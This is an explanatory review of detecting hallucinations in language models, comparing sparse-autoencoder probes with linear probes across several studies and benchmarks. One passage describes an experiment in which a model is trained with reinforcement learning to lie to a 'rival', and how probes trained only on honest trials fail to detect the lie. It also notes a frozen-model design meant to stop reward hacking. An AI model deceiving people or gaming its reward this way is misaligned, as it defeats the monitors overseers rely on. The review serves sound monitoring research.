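# Detecting hallucinations and false claims: sparse autoencoder features compared with linear probes

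## How the two kinds of detector work

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is fluent but false, or when it makes claims that a document supplied by the user does not support. Some detection methods compare the text with a reference source, or sample several answers and look for disagreement. Others use the model's internal activations, the long vectors of numbers it computes to produce each token, which carry some information about whether the answer is right. A small classifier can turn an activation into a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong.

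There are two main designs for such a classifier. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight fitted to labelled examples and adds up the results. An SAE probe first passes the activation through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained without labels. The SAE rewrites the activation as a few active entries from a dictionary of many thousands, and the classifier receives only those entries. Many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a language. What this extra step adds over a linear probe is mostly an empirical question, though theory answers a small part of it.

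### Three targets under one name

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 frameworks for the term, and uses it for every kind of error a model makes. Studies of detectors use the word for at least three detection targets, each with its own kind of label.

In the simplest setting, the model processes a sentence it did not write, and the detector predicts whether that sentence is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of such sentences from simple templates, such as statements that a city is in a certain country. They define truth as factuality and distinguish it from related notions such as answering a question correctly.

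A detector for a question-answering system has to judge the system's own answers. Orgad and colleagues ask the model a question, let it answer freely, compare the answer with a reference and label it 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. The resulting dataset is specific to that model, because another model gets different questions wrong. They leave out refusals, which are easy to classify without a detector, and *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) does the same.

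When the model answers from a supplied document, the label can record whether the document supports the answer. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, mention a common division of errors into "fact-conflicting" and "input-conflicting", and an answer can have one error without the other. Suppose a company was founded in 1921 but the document gives 1912. A detector for false answers should flag "1912" and accept "1921", while a detector for unsupported answers should do the opposite.

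### Activations and linear probes

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the stream as the communication channel between layers. The activation h is the value of the stream at one layer and one token. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model used in many of the experiments, h is a list of 3,584 numbers.

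Whoever builds a probe has to pick the layer and the token. The last token of the answer is a common choice. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the exact answer tokens, the ones whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probe then computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the products, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid σ converts the result to a probability p between 0 and 1. The weights usually come from logistic regression. Given examples with labels y of 0 or 1, an optimiser searches for the w and b that minimise the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), often with a penalty on large weights. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat surface, called a hyperplane, and the probe predicts one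 class on each side of it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) identifies the "truth direction" with w, the normal vector of such a surface.

Marks and Tegmark propose a probe that needs no optimiser. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. This difference-of-means probe, which they call mass-mean, can give a different direction from logistic regression. Suppose truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood moves it by (−1, 0), while an unrelated property, say sentence length, adds either (3, 3) or (−3, −3) with equal chance. True statements then lie at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction, but no threshold on it classifies more than three of the four points correctly. Logistic regression converges on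 (1, −1), which differs from the truth direction but separates all four points because it cancels the effect of sentence length.

For test data that resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the simple version to σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. This is classical linear discriminant analysis, and in the example it would tilt the direction back towards (1, −1). In their experiments, difference-of-means probes classify about as accurately as logistic regression, but editing activations along the difference of means changes the model's output more. Two probes with the same accuracy can therefore have different directions, so comparing an SAE feature with "the" truth direction can give different results depending on which probe is used.

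### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis for why: the model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. SAEs are an attempt to recover those directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves of an SAE in a form that amounts to

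f = act(W_enc h + b_enc) for the encoder, and

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec for the decoder.

The matrix W_enc has one row for each of M dictionary entries, with M far larger than the length of h. Multiplying it by h and adding b_enc gives M pre-activations, and the activation rule act sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec for the entries that are still active. Lieberum and colleagues call the entries latents, to distinguish them from the concepts ("features") that the language model supposedly represents; many papers use "feature" for both. Most of the hallucination studies use Lieberum and colleagues' public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

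Three activation rules are in common use. Applied to four pre-activations, 0.3, 2.0, 0.9 and −1.0, they give different results:

| Rule | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every value above zero | 0.3, 2.0, 0.9, 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold θ = 1 | every value above θ, unchanged | 0, 2.0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with K = 2 | the K largest values | 0, 2.0, 0.9, 0 |

In practice, each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, fitted during training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that ReLU keeps weak positive values even when the concept is absent. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks the genuine values. In the example, subtracting 1 from every number would reduce the 2.0 to 1.0. JumpReLU's threshold removes the weak values and leaves the 2.0 unchanged.

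Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², usually with a penalty for using many latents. The penalty is commonly based on the sum of the latents' values (L1) in ReLU SAEs and the number of active latents (L0) in JumpReLU SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK because it fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty. None of these objectives depends on whether a statement is true, so a latent for truth will appear only if it helps to reconstruct activations while using few latents.

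The SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect. When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE had therefore missed some information that GPT-4 used. The latents are also computed from h, so they cannot contain information that h lacks. At best, they make the information in h easier for a simple classifier to use.

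### From latents to a classifier

To build an SAE probe, researchers choose latents, decide how to handle multiple tokens, and fit a classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use a typical recipe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They run the training examples through the encoder, compute each latent's mean value over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two means, with k often 16 or 128. They then fit a logistic regression on these latents with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero.

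The result is a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Gurnee and colleagues defined the term for individual neurons, and SAE researchers later adopted it. Testing every set of k latents is infeasible, since there are more than 10^68 ways to choose 16 latents from 131,072. Difference in means is a rough shortcut. It scores each latent separately, so it can pick near-duplicates, and it tends to rank latents with large values above ones that separate the classes cleanly at a small scale. Gurnee and colleagues list other scores, including the mutual information between a unit and the label, and the size of the weights in an L1-penalised dense probe. For k = 1, Gao and colleagues fit a logistic regression to each latent and keep the one with the lowest loss.

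An answer usually has many tokens, each with its own list of latent values, and pooling combines these lists into one. Mean pooling averages each latent over the tokens, while max pooling keeps its highest value. If a latent reaches 10 on one token of a wrong date in a 200-token answer and is zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.05 and its maximum is 10. Max pooling preserves this brief signal, but extra tokens can raise the maximum and never lower it, so the score can depend partly on the answer's length.

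Pooling can also easily make the comparison unfair, so an SAE probe that uses the whole answer should be compared with a dense probe that does too. Max pooling suits latents, which are zero most of the time, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly on the raw dimensions of h, which have no individual meaning. As a stronger dense baseline, they used attention pooling, which fits two vectors to the data. One vector, q, determines each token's weight, and the other, v, determines its score. The output is the weighted sum of the scores.

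### Scoring a detector

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

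AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, so it does not require choosing a threshold for flagging them. It is easy to misread for sparse latents. A latent that fires on 30% of hallucinations and never on a correct answer raises no false alarms, yet its AUROC is only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, because the other 70% of hallucinations tie with the correct answers at zero.

### What theory predicts

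A one-latent detector raises the alarm when the latent's value exceeds some c ≥ 0. Latent i has the pre-activation wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Under JumpReLU, the latent exceeds c exactly when its pre-activation exceeds both c and the threshold θᵢ; ReLU is the case where θᵢ is zero. The detector therefore divides activation space with a single plane. A linear probe can use any plane, including that one, so the best linear classifier is at least as accurate as the best one-latent detector on the same distribution. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) treats a probe on the residual stream as an upper bound for SAE probes on in-domain data. For the single JumpReLU latents in the paper's main comparison, this argument supports the bound, but only for accuracy and the best possible plane.

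The guarantee no longer holds with two latents. Suppose the activation is a single number h, with hallucinations at h = −2 and h = 2 and two correct answers, both at h = 0. A linear classifier on h has only one threshold, so it can separate only one of the hallucinations from the correct answers, and its best accuracy is 75%. Two ReLU latents, max(0, h − 1) and max(0, −h − 1), have values (1, 0) at h = 2, (0, 1) at h = −2, and (0, 0) for the correct answers. A rule that flags a hallucination when the two values sum to more than ½ gets 100%. A classifier that is linear in the latents can therefore have a nonlinear boundary in h. It is in effect a neural network with one hidden layer, whose hidden units were trained for another purpose.

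With TopK, one latent is enough to separate the two correct answers from the two hallucinations. Suppose three latents have pre-activations h, −h and the constant 1, and TopK keeps only the largest. The constant latent is then active whenever h lies between −1 and 1, which is true for both correct answers and neither hallucination. Whether a TopK latent is active depends on the pre-activations of all the other latents, so the region where it is active can have many sides.

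The guarantee also applies only to accuracy, not to AUROC. Ranking the same four points by h places one hallucination above both correct answers and the other below both, for an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking by −h gives the same result. The single latent max(0, h − 1) still ranks the first hallucination above both correct answers, but it maps the other three points to zero. This turns the two misordered pairs into ties, which count half, and raises the AUROC to 0.75. A single latent can therefore beat a linear probe on AUROC without contradicting the guarantee, even on the same distribution.

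Bent boundaries are probably less necessary than a one-dimensional example suggests. In 3,584 dimensions, a plane can separate 3,585 points in general position however they are labeled, so a linear probe trained on a few thousand examples is more likely to have too much flexibility than too little. The theory above concerns the best possible plane, but logistic regression has to find one from a finite sample and may fit noise when there are few labels. A one-latent SAE probe picks from a fixed list of directions and fits only a scale and an offset. If the list contains a good direction, it can outperform the linear probe on small training sets without contradicting the theory.

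### The hope of better transfer

A test is in-distribution when its examples resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different dataset, task or topic. The difference matters because a classifier can rely on a confound, a property that correlates with the label in one dataset, instead of on truth. Marks and Tegmark report that, for their statements about cities, the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85. When the statements are negated with "not", the correlation becomes −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still rates "France" as the most probable country. A probe that had learned to detect probable text would do well on the plain statements and could fall below chance on the negated ones.

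A dense probe can spread small weights over thousands of dimensions and absorb many accidental cues at once. SAE probes are meant to leave these cues out by using only a few meaningful latents, and so to transfer better. Gurnee and colleagues favour sparse probes in general, arguing that their low capacity hinders them from memorising correlated patterns. Before testing the idea, Kantamneni and colleagues expected a basis of interpretable latents to provide a useful inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others).

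The weakness of using labels to select latents is that some of those latents may be confounds. If the hallucinated answers in a training set happen to contain more dates than the correct ones, a latent for dates will show a large difference in means and enter the probe. In a probe with 16 latents, it may displace a better one. Sparsity alone doesn't prevent this, but it keeps the list short enough for a person to review and remove the latent for dates.

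### Cost

The linear probe takes far less computation than the SAE. Chen and colleagues use SAEs with 131,072 latents on the 3,584-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 9B. Encoding one token at one layer takes 131,072 × 3,584 multiplications, or about 470 million, while the probe takes 3,584. Gemma itself performs very roughly nine billion multiplications per token, one for each parameter, so the SAE adds around 5%.

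A detector that uses only 100 latents, chosen in advance, can avoid most of that computation. With JumpReLU, each latent needs only its own row of W_enc and its own threshold, so the count falls to 100 × 3,584, or about 358,000. This doesn't work for TopK, which requires a partial sort, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out. Determining whether a latent is among the K largest requires computing the others too.

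Training an SAE dictionary takes far more compute than fitting a linear probe. Lieberum and colleagues used compute equal to more than 20% of GPT-3's training budget on their collection of SAEs and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, whereas fitting a logistic regression to a few thousand labelled examples takes very little compute. Developers can skip dictionary training if the model has public SAEs. Otherwise, they have to train a dictionary before their first experiment with an SAE probe, while a linear probe needs only the activations and labels.

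## What supervised linear probes achieve

An SAE probe is worth the extra effort only if it does better than a linear probe trained on the same labels. Azaria and Mitchell set an early baseline in 2023 with SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). They ran true and false statements through a language model and trained a small neural network to predict, from the hidden state at the last token, which statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the method failed on negated sentences, so its high scores on plain statements had not shown that it detected truth.

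### Fabricated entities in long answers

Later studies moved from single statements to long answers, which mix true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each token as the model generates it. The probes detect fabricated entities, such as invented names, dates or citations. Earlier fact-checking systems rewrite an answer as a list of claims, without recording which tokens each claim came from. An entity has a clear first and last token, so every token in it can take the entity's label.

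To get answers full of entities, Obeso and colleagues used LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and built LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. The new prompts ask about specialist topics, famous people and landmark court cases, or ask for references. The model under study answers each prompt, then Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet marks the entities in the answer, searches the web for evidence and labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers count the last two labels as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person can get the same label as an invented one.

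They checked these labels in two ways. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. They also inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

If the pipeline also made mistakes at those rates in the test data, and made them at random, even a perfect detector of fabricated entities would get an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against the pipeline's labels, whatever the share of fabricated entities. The probes score higher, so either the labels are more accurate on real answers than on the doctored passages, or the mistakes are partly predictable from the activations and the probes have learned them too. Obscurity could make the mistakes predictable, because a little-known entity is hard to find on the web and also hard for the model to recall.

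The linear probe is a logistic classifier on the activation at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It has to cope with entities that are only partly wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last two digits, so it makes little sense to demand a high score for "born". The training loss is

(1 − ω) Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ),

where BCE is the usual logistic-regression loss. The first sum runs over tokens and gives those inside an entity ten times the weight of the rest. The second runs over entities and uses only the highest token score in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts with a signal from every token and ends with one from the most telling token in each entity. At test time, an entity's score is again its highest token score.

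Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger detector with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe. LoRA training can change the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect, whereas a linear probe leaves them unchanged. It can also change the model's output. With a penalty on such changes, the LoRA detector for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B still reached 0.890 and left the model's predictions almost unchanged. The 0.90 in the paper's abstract is the LoRA detector's score for Llama-3.3-70B. The linear probe scores 0.87, which is a fairer comparison for an SAE probe on an unmodified model.

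The training set for these two Llama models has about 25,000 answers. Each model generated 8,000 long answers to LongFact and LongFact++ prompts. The smaller one also generated 2,000 short answers to questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and the larger one generated 1,000. Three other models generated 2,000 long answers each.

The main baselines measure the model's uncertainty. Perplexity and entropy are computed from its next-token probabilities. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. None of the three learns from labels, so some of the probes' lead may come from training on 25,000 annotated answers. The table gives AUROC values.

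| Test set | Model | Best of the three baselines | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
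| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.09 to 0.23 higher than the best baseline's. The evidence for the probe is weaker on short answers, where plain entropy does better for the 8B model on TriviaQA. The AUROC values also overstate how usable the detector is. At a threshold that flags 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, the probe catches 59% of the hallucinated entities for the 8B model and 65% for the 70B model.

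The linear probe was not trained on HealthBench or MATH, so both test transfer. It does as well on HealthBench's medical prompts as on LongFact. The subject is new, but the task is still to find fabricated entities in a long answer. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is a bigger change because its solutions contain no entities to check. Obeso and colleagues score each solution by its highest token score and test whether this predicts a wrong answer. That maximum tends to rise with length, so the probe may succeed partly because harder problems need longer solutions.

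The form of the training answers matters more than their subject. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones trailed those trained on long ones by about 0.10, and training on more short answers did not close the gap. This is a problem because most hallucination datasets consist of short answers, which are far cheaper to label.

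LoRA probes also worked on text from other models, usually scoring 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In that setting, the detector can only use its own model's processing of the finished text, without access to the activations of the model that wrote it. Larger detector models did better, and every detector was better at detecting errors in text written by smaller models.

Obeso and colleagues don't consider the detectors ready for deployment. In one trial, the model stopped and declined to answer as soon as a LoRA detector's score for any token passed a threshold. The answers it still gave were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The entity labels also fit some errors badly, such as crediting a real book to a real author who did not write it, because neither name is fabricated.

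### Probes as a training reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B, with prompts from LongFact++. The "features" of the title are the outputs of supervised probes. The work involved no SAE latents, so it provides no direct evidence about SAE detectors.

One probe locates entities in the model's answer, and another estimates how likely each one is to be hallucinated. When that likelihood is high, the model gets a prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. Their scores, multiplied by the base model's ratings for legibility and relevance, become the reward in reinforcement learning. All four probes use attention to combine information across tokens, so they are more flexible than a plain linear probe. During training,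 the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by altering its own activations.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of the gain depends on running the probes alongside the model. The trained model on its own accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing, which reduces later errors, and the corrections themselves account for the other 13. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web article on the work, reports that the effect of inserted corrections on later errors gave a 24.9% reduction in hallucinations even without the reinforcement learning.

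The probe that classifies entities had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked the entities. In the running system, another probe has to find them first. At a fixed threshold, 85% of the entities that this system flagged were hallucinated, but it caught only 56% of all hallucinations. Gemini labelled both the training data and the final evaluation, so any consistent bias in its judgements would inflate the system's scores. The system is attractive because it is cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

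### How close to linear the signal is

Attention probes, LoRA and SAPLMA's neural network all add complexity to a linear classifier. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this complexity adds very little on one common kind of test. In both studies, the model processes a true and a false answer supplied by the benchmark, rather than writing its own, and the probe has to tell which is which.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of 400 items each. The models were compressed to four bits per weight so that they fit on a consumer graphics card. Linear probes at the best layer had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, and a neural network with two hidden layers never beat them by more than 0.01. Picking the best of around 30 layers with only 80 test items per dataset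 probably inflates these numbers a little.

Methods that sample several answers and look for disagreement scored no higher than 0.541 in the same study. The comparison is unfair to them because they use only the question, not the supplied answer, and so give the true and false answers the same score. Aiersilan therefore attributes the result to the test format.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used a similar format with more data. They took 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and about 26,000 from two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. Logistic regression at the best layer averaged 0.952 across three models and three datasets. They compared it with twelve more elaborate designs, such as tracking how activations change between layers or translating activations into vocabulary scores.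 Eleven of these scored between 0.680 and 0.890 on the main test. The twelfth has no score on that test because it only aligns one dataset with another.

These designs are weak competitors because many of them discard most of the activation before classifying it. Lee and colleagues present them as controlled tests of particular ideas. Two other comparisons are more informative. A neural network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in every condition, and a published detector that applies attention across layers averaged 0.928. Strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights) mattered more than the design, raising logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957 on instruction-tuned models.

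They then tested how much of the signal lies along one direction, the difference δ between the two class means. Projecting every activation onto δ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. Much of the remaining gap to 0.952 comes from correlated noise, as in the earlier example with sentence length. Changing the direction to Σ⁻¹δ again corrects for this noise, but the covariance Σ is hard to estimate with about 4,000 dimensions. An estimator that shrinks Σ towards a simpler form raised the AUROC to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap with a classifier that is still linear.

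Their most striking result is weaker evidence than it appears. When they removed δ from the activations, detection fell to 0.499, and they conclude that the mean shift is necessary. But logistic regression would fall to chance on any dataset after this removal. Removing δ gives the two classes the same mean in the training data, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at w = 0. Since the loss is convex, that point is the minimum, and the fitted probe gives every example the same score. Only a nonlinear classifier could show whether any signal remains after the removal. The better evidence for linearity is that the neural network did no better than the linear probe on the full activations.

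A sparse probe using only 200 individual dimensions of the activation, about 5% of the total, still scored 0.933, and 100 dimensions picked at random gave 0.840. The signal is therefore spread widely over the raw dimensions. The top 20 dimensions also changed between training splits, with only four in common across all five splits. With 200 or fewer labeled examples, a classifier restricted to three directions beat full logistic regression, but full logistic regression did better from 500 examples. This is consistent with the earlier point that an SAE probe could win on small training sets.

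The mean shift transfers poorly between datasets. The δ directions from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even after adapting to 500 examples from the new dataset, a probe for Mistral-7B averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for a probe trained on that dataset. Lee and colleagues attribute this to different types of hallucination. They point out that two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category, have a similarity of 0.85. But both halves come from the same benchmark, so a quirk in how its creators wrote the answers would appear in both.

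In a small pilot reported among the limitations, the δ direction taken from supplied TruthfulQA answers did slightly worse than guessing (AUROC 0.477) on answers that the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written itself. This is the most important result for anyone who wants to monitor a working chatbot. Obeso and colleagues showed that a linear probe trained directly on model-written text can still work, but a score of 0.95 on supplied answers does not predict how well the same direction will do on model-written ones.

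### What else a probe can pick up

One reason for such poor transfer may be that supplied answers contain clues unrelated to truth. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) looked for hallucinations without using a language model's activations, relying instead on a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector representing its general meaning. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, where a language model wrote the false answers, the similarity between question and answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.941. Aiersilan's probes scored at least 0.997 on questions from the same benchmark, but a crude comparison of texts achieves most of that performance.

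Marín also collected 212 false answers from a person who had to reply from memory to questions they could not answer. The encoder test picked the true answer from a pair in 69% to 78% of these cases, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. Plausible false answers that Claude wrote to the same questions were about as hard to detect as the human ones, so prompting a model to invent falsehoods does not always make them easier to detect.

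On TruthfulQA, a classifier can partly tell true answers from false ones by their text alone. Logistic regression on the encoder's vectors did so with an AUROC of 0.731. Marín attributes this to writing style, since the true answers tend to be longer and hedged while the false ones are short and confident, but the paper does not test this explanation directly. Length alone cannot explain the score, because a length-only classifier from Lee and colleagues reached only 0.546 on TruthfulQA, but hedging might. Some of the 0.731 could also come from the content of the answers, which the vectors represent too. Probes on language-model activations score between 0.90 and 0.94 on this dataset, so they probably use more than style. Still, a score of 0.73 on TruthfulQA is not evidence that a detector needs the model's internals, and the right baseline for any probe is a text-only classifier trained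 on the same answers. In RAGTruth, a benchmark of document-based answers, detectors can use the type of task as a similar shortcut.

Training labels sometimes don't determine what a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. With allies, the true bit always equals the answer that the game prescribes, so a probe trained only on ally trials gets the same labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

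Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and they included labelled lies, which a real monitor may not have. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe could be recovering a copy of it. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which counts against simple copying.

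Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes, both trained on ally trials. One was trained anew for each instruction, and the other was trained on a reference instruction and reused unchanged. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986.

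The failure on negated sentences is much the same in structure. Jayabahu compares the game to work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024). They found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two. The equivalent for TruthfulQA would be to add blunt true answers and hedged false ones.

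## Sparse probing across many classification tasks

An SAE probe may outperform a linear probe even when the linear probe scores well. To find out how often this happens, Kantamneni and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Only five of these questions are about whether an answer or statement is true, so the study is mainly evidence about SAE probes in general. Other questions include whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and whether a text message is spam.

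### Adding SAE probes to a toolbox

Most of the experiments use Gemma 2 9B. The model processes a text of 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the classifier receives the layer-20 activation at the last token. The baselines are five standard methods applied to the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, a nearest-neighbour method, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. Plain logistic regression performed best more often than any other baseline.

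The SAE probes use 16 or 128 latents from Lieberum and colleagues' public SAEs, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. In a preliminary comparison, dictionary size made little difference. Probes did better with more latents, and also with SAEs that keep more latents active per token, even though sparsity was expected to be the advantage of SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the least sparse SAE of each size.

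Kantamneni and colleagues simulate a user who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. The user trains the five baselines, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and records its AUROC on the test data. The user then repeats the procedure with the SAE probes added to the candidates. The change in test AUROC measures how much the SAE probes help that user. Counting how often an SAE probe beats the baselines would be misleading, because with 113 datasets and several SAE probes for each, some will win by luck, and a user can't know in advance which ones.

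Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A user who chooses between them by validation score picks the SAE probe and gets a test score 0.02 lower than logistic regression would have given.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, adding SAE probes to the baseline methods led to an SAE probe being selected on 14 of the 113 datasets and slightly lowered the average test score. This procedure slightly disadvantages SAE probes, because each additional candidate is another chance to select a method that did well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline on test data, and the baseline still scored higher on average.

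They expected this result with plentiful data, but hoped that SAE probes would do better in four harder conditions.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolbox with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolbox with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
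| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better |

The last two conditions need a different comparison because their validation data don't resemble the test data and are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

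The results on small training sets count against the idea that a short list of ready-made directions helps when labels are few. With only a handful of examples, several methods get a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues break ties in favour of the SAE probe. Adding SAE probes to the available methods therefore usually led to one being chosen at the smallest training sizes, but it didn't improve the average test score. SAE probes could still help on particular datasets without raising the average, but the user would need some way to recognise those datasets beforehand.

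Kantamneni and colleagues found similar results on Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of SAEs in every condition they tested, but they did not test distribution shift on that model. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, they compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Scores rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The choice of layer may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and used the SAEs for that layer. Each layer has its own dictionary, and another layer's dictionary might contain a better latent for a given task. A fairer comparison would use validation data to select the layer for each method. The baselines might lose very little from this, since on Llama their best layer was only slightly better than the others.

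### The datasets about truth

The five truth datasets come from SciQ (science exam questions), TruthfulQA, PIQA (everyday physical tasks), QuaRTz (reasoning about cause and effect) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general common sense). In all five, the probe judges text supplied by the benchmark. One SciQ prompt, for example, contains a question about what happens when light interacts with the atmosphere, followed by the answer "prism effect", and the probe has to predict that this answer is wrong. None of the datasets tests whether a probe can detect errors in answers that Gemma wrote.

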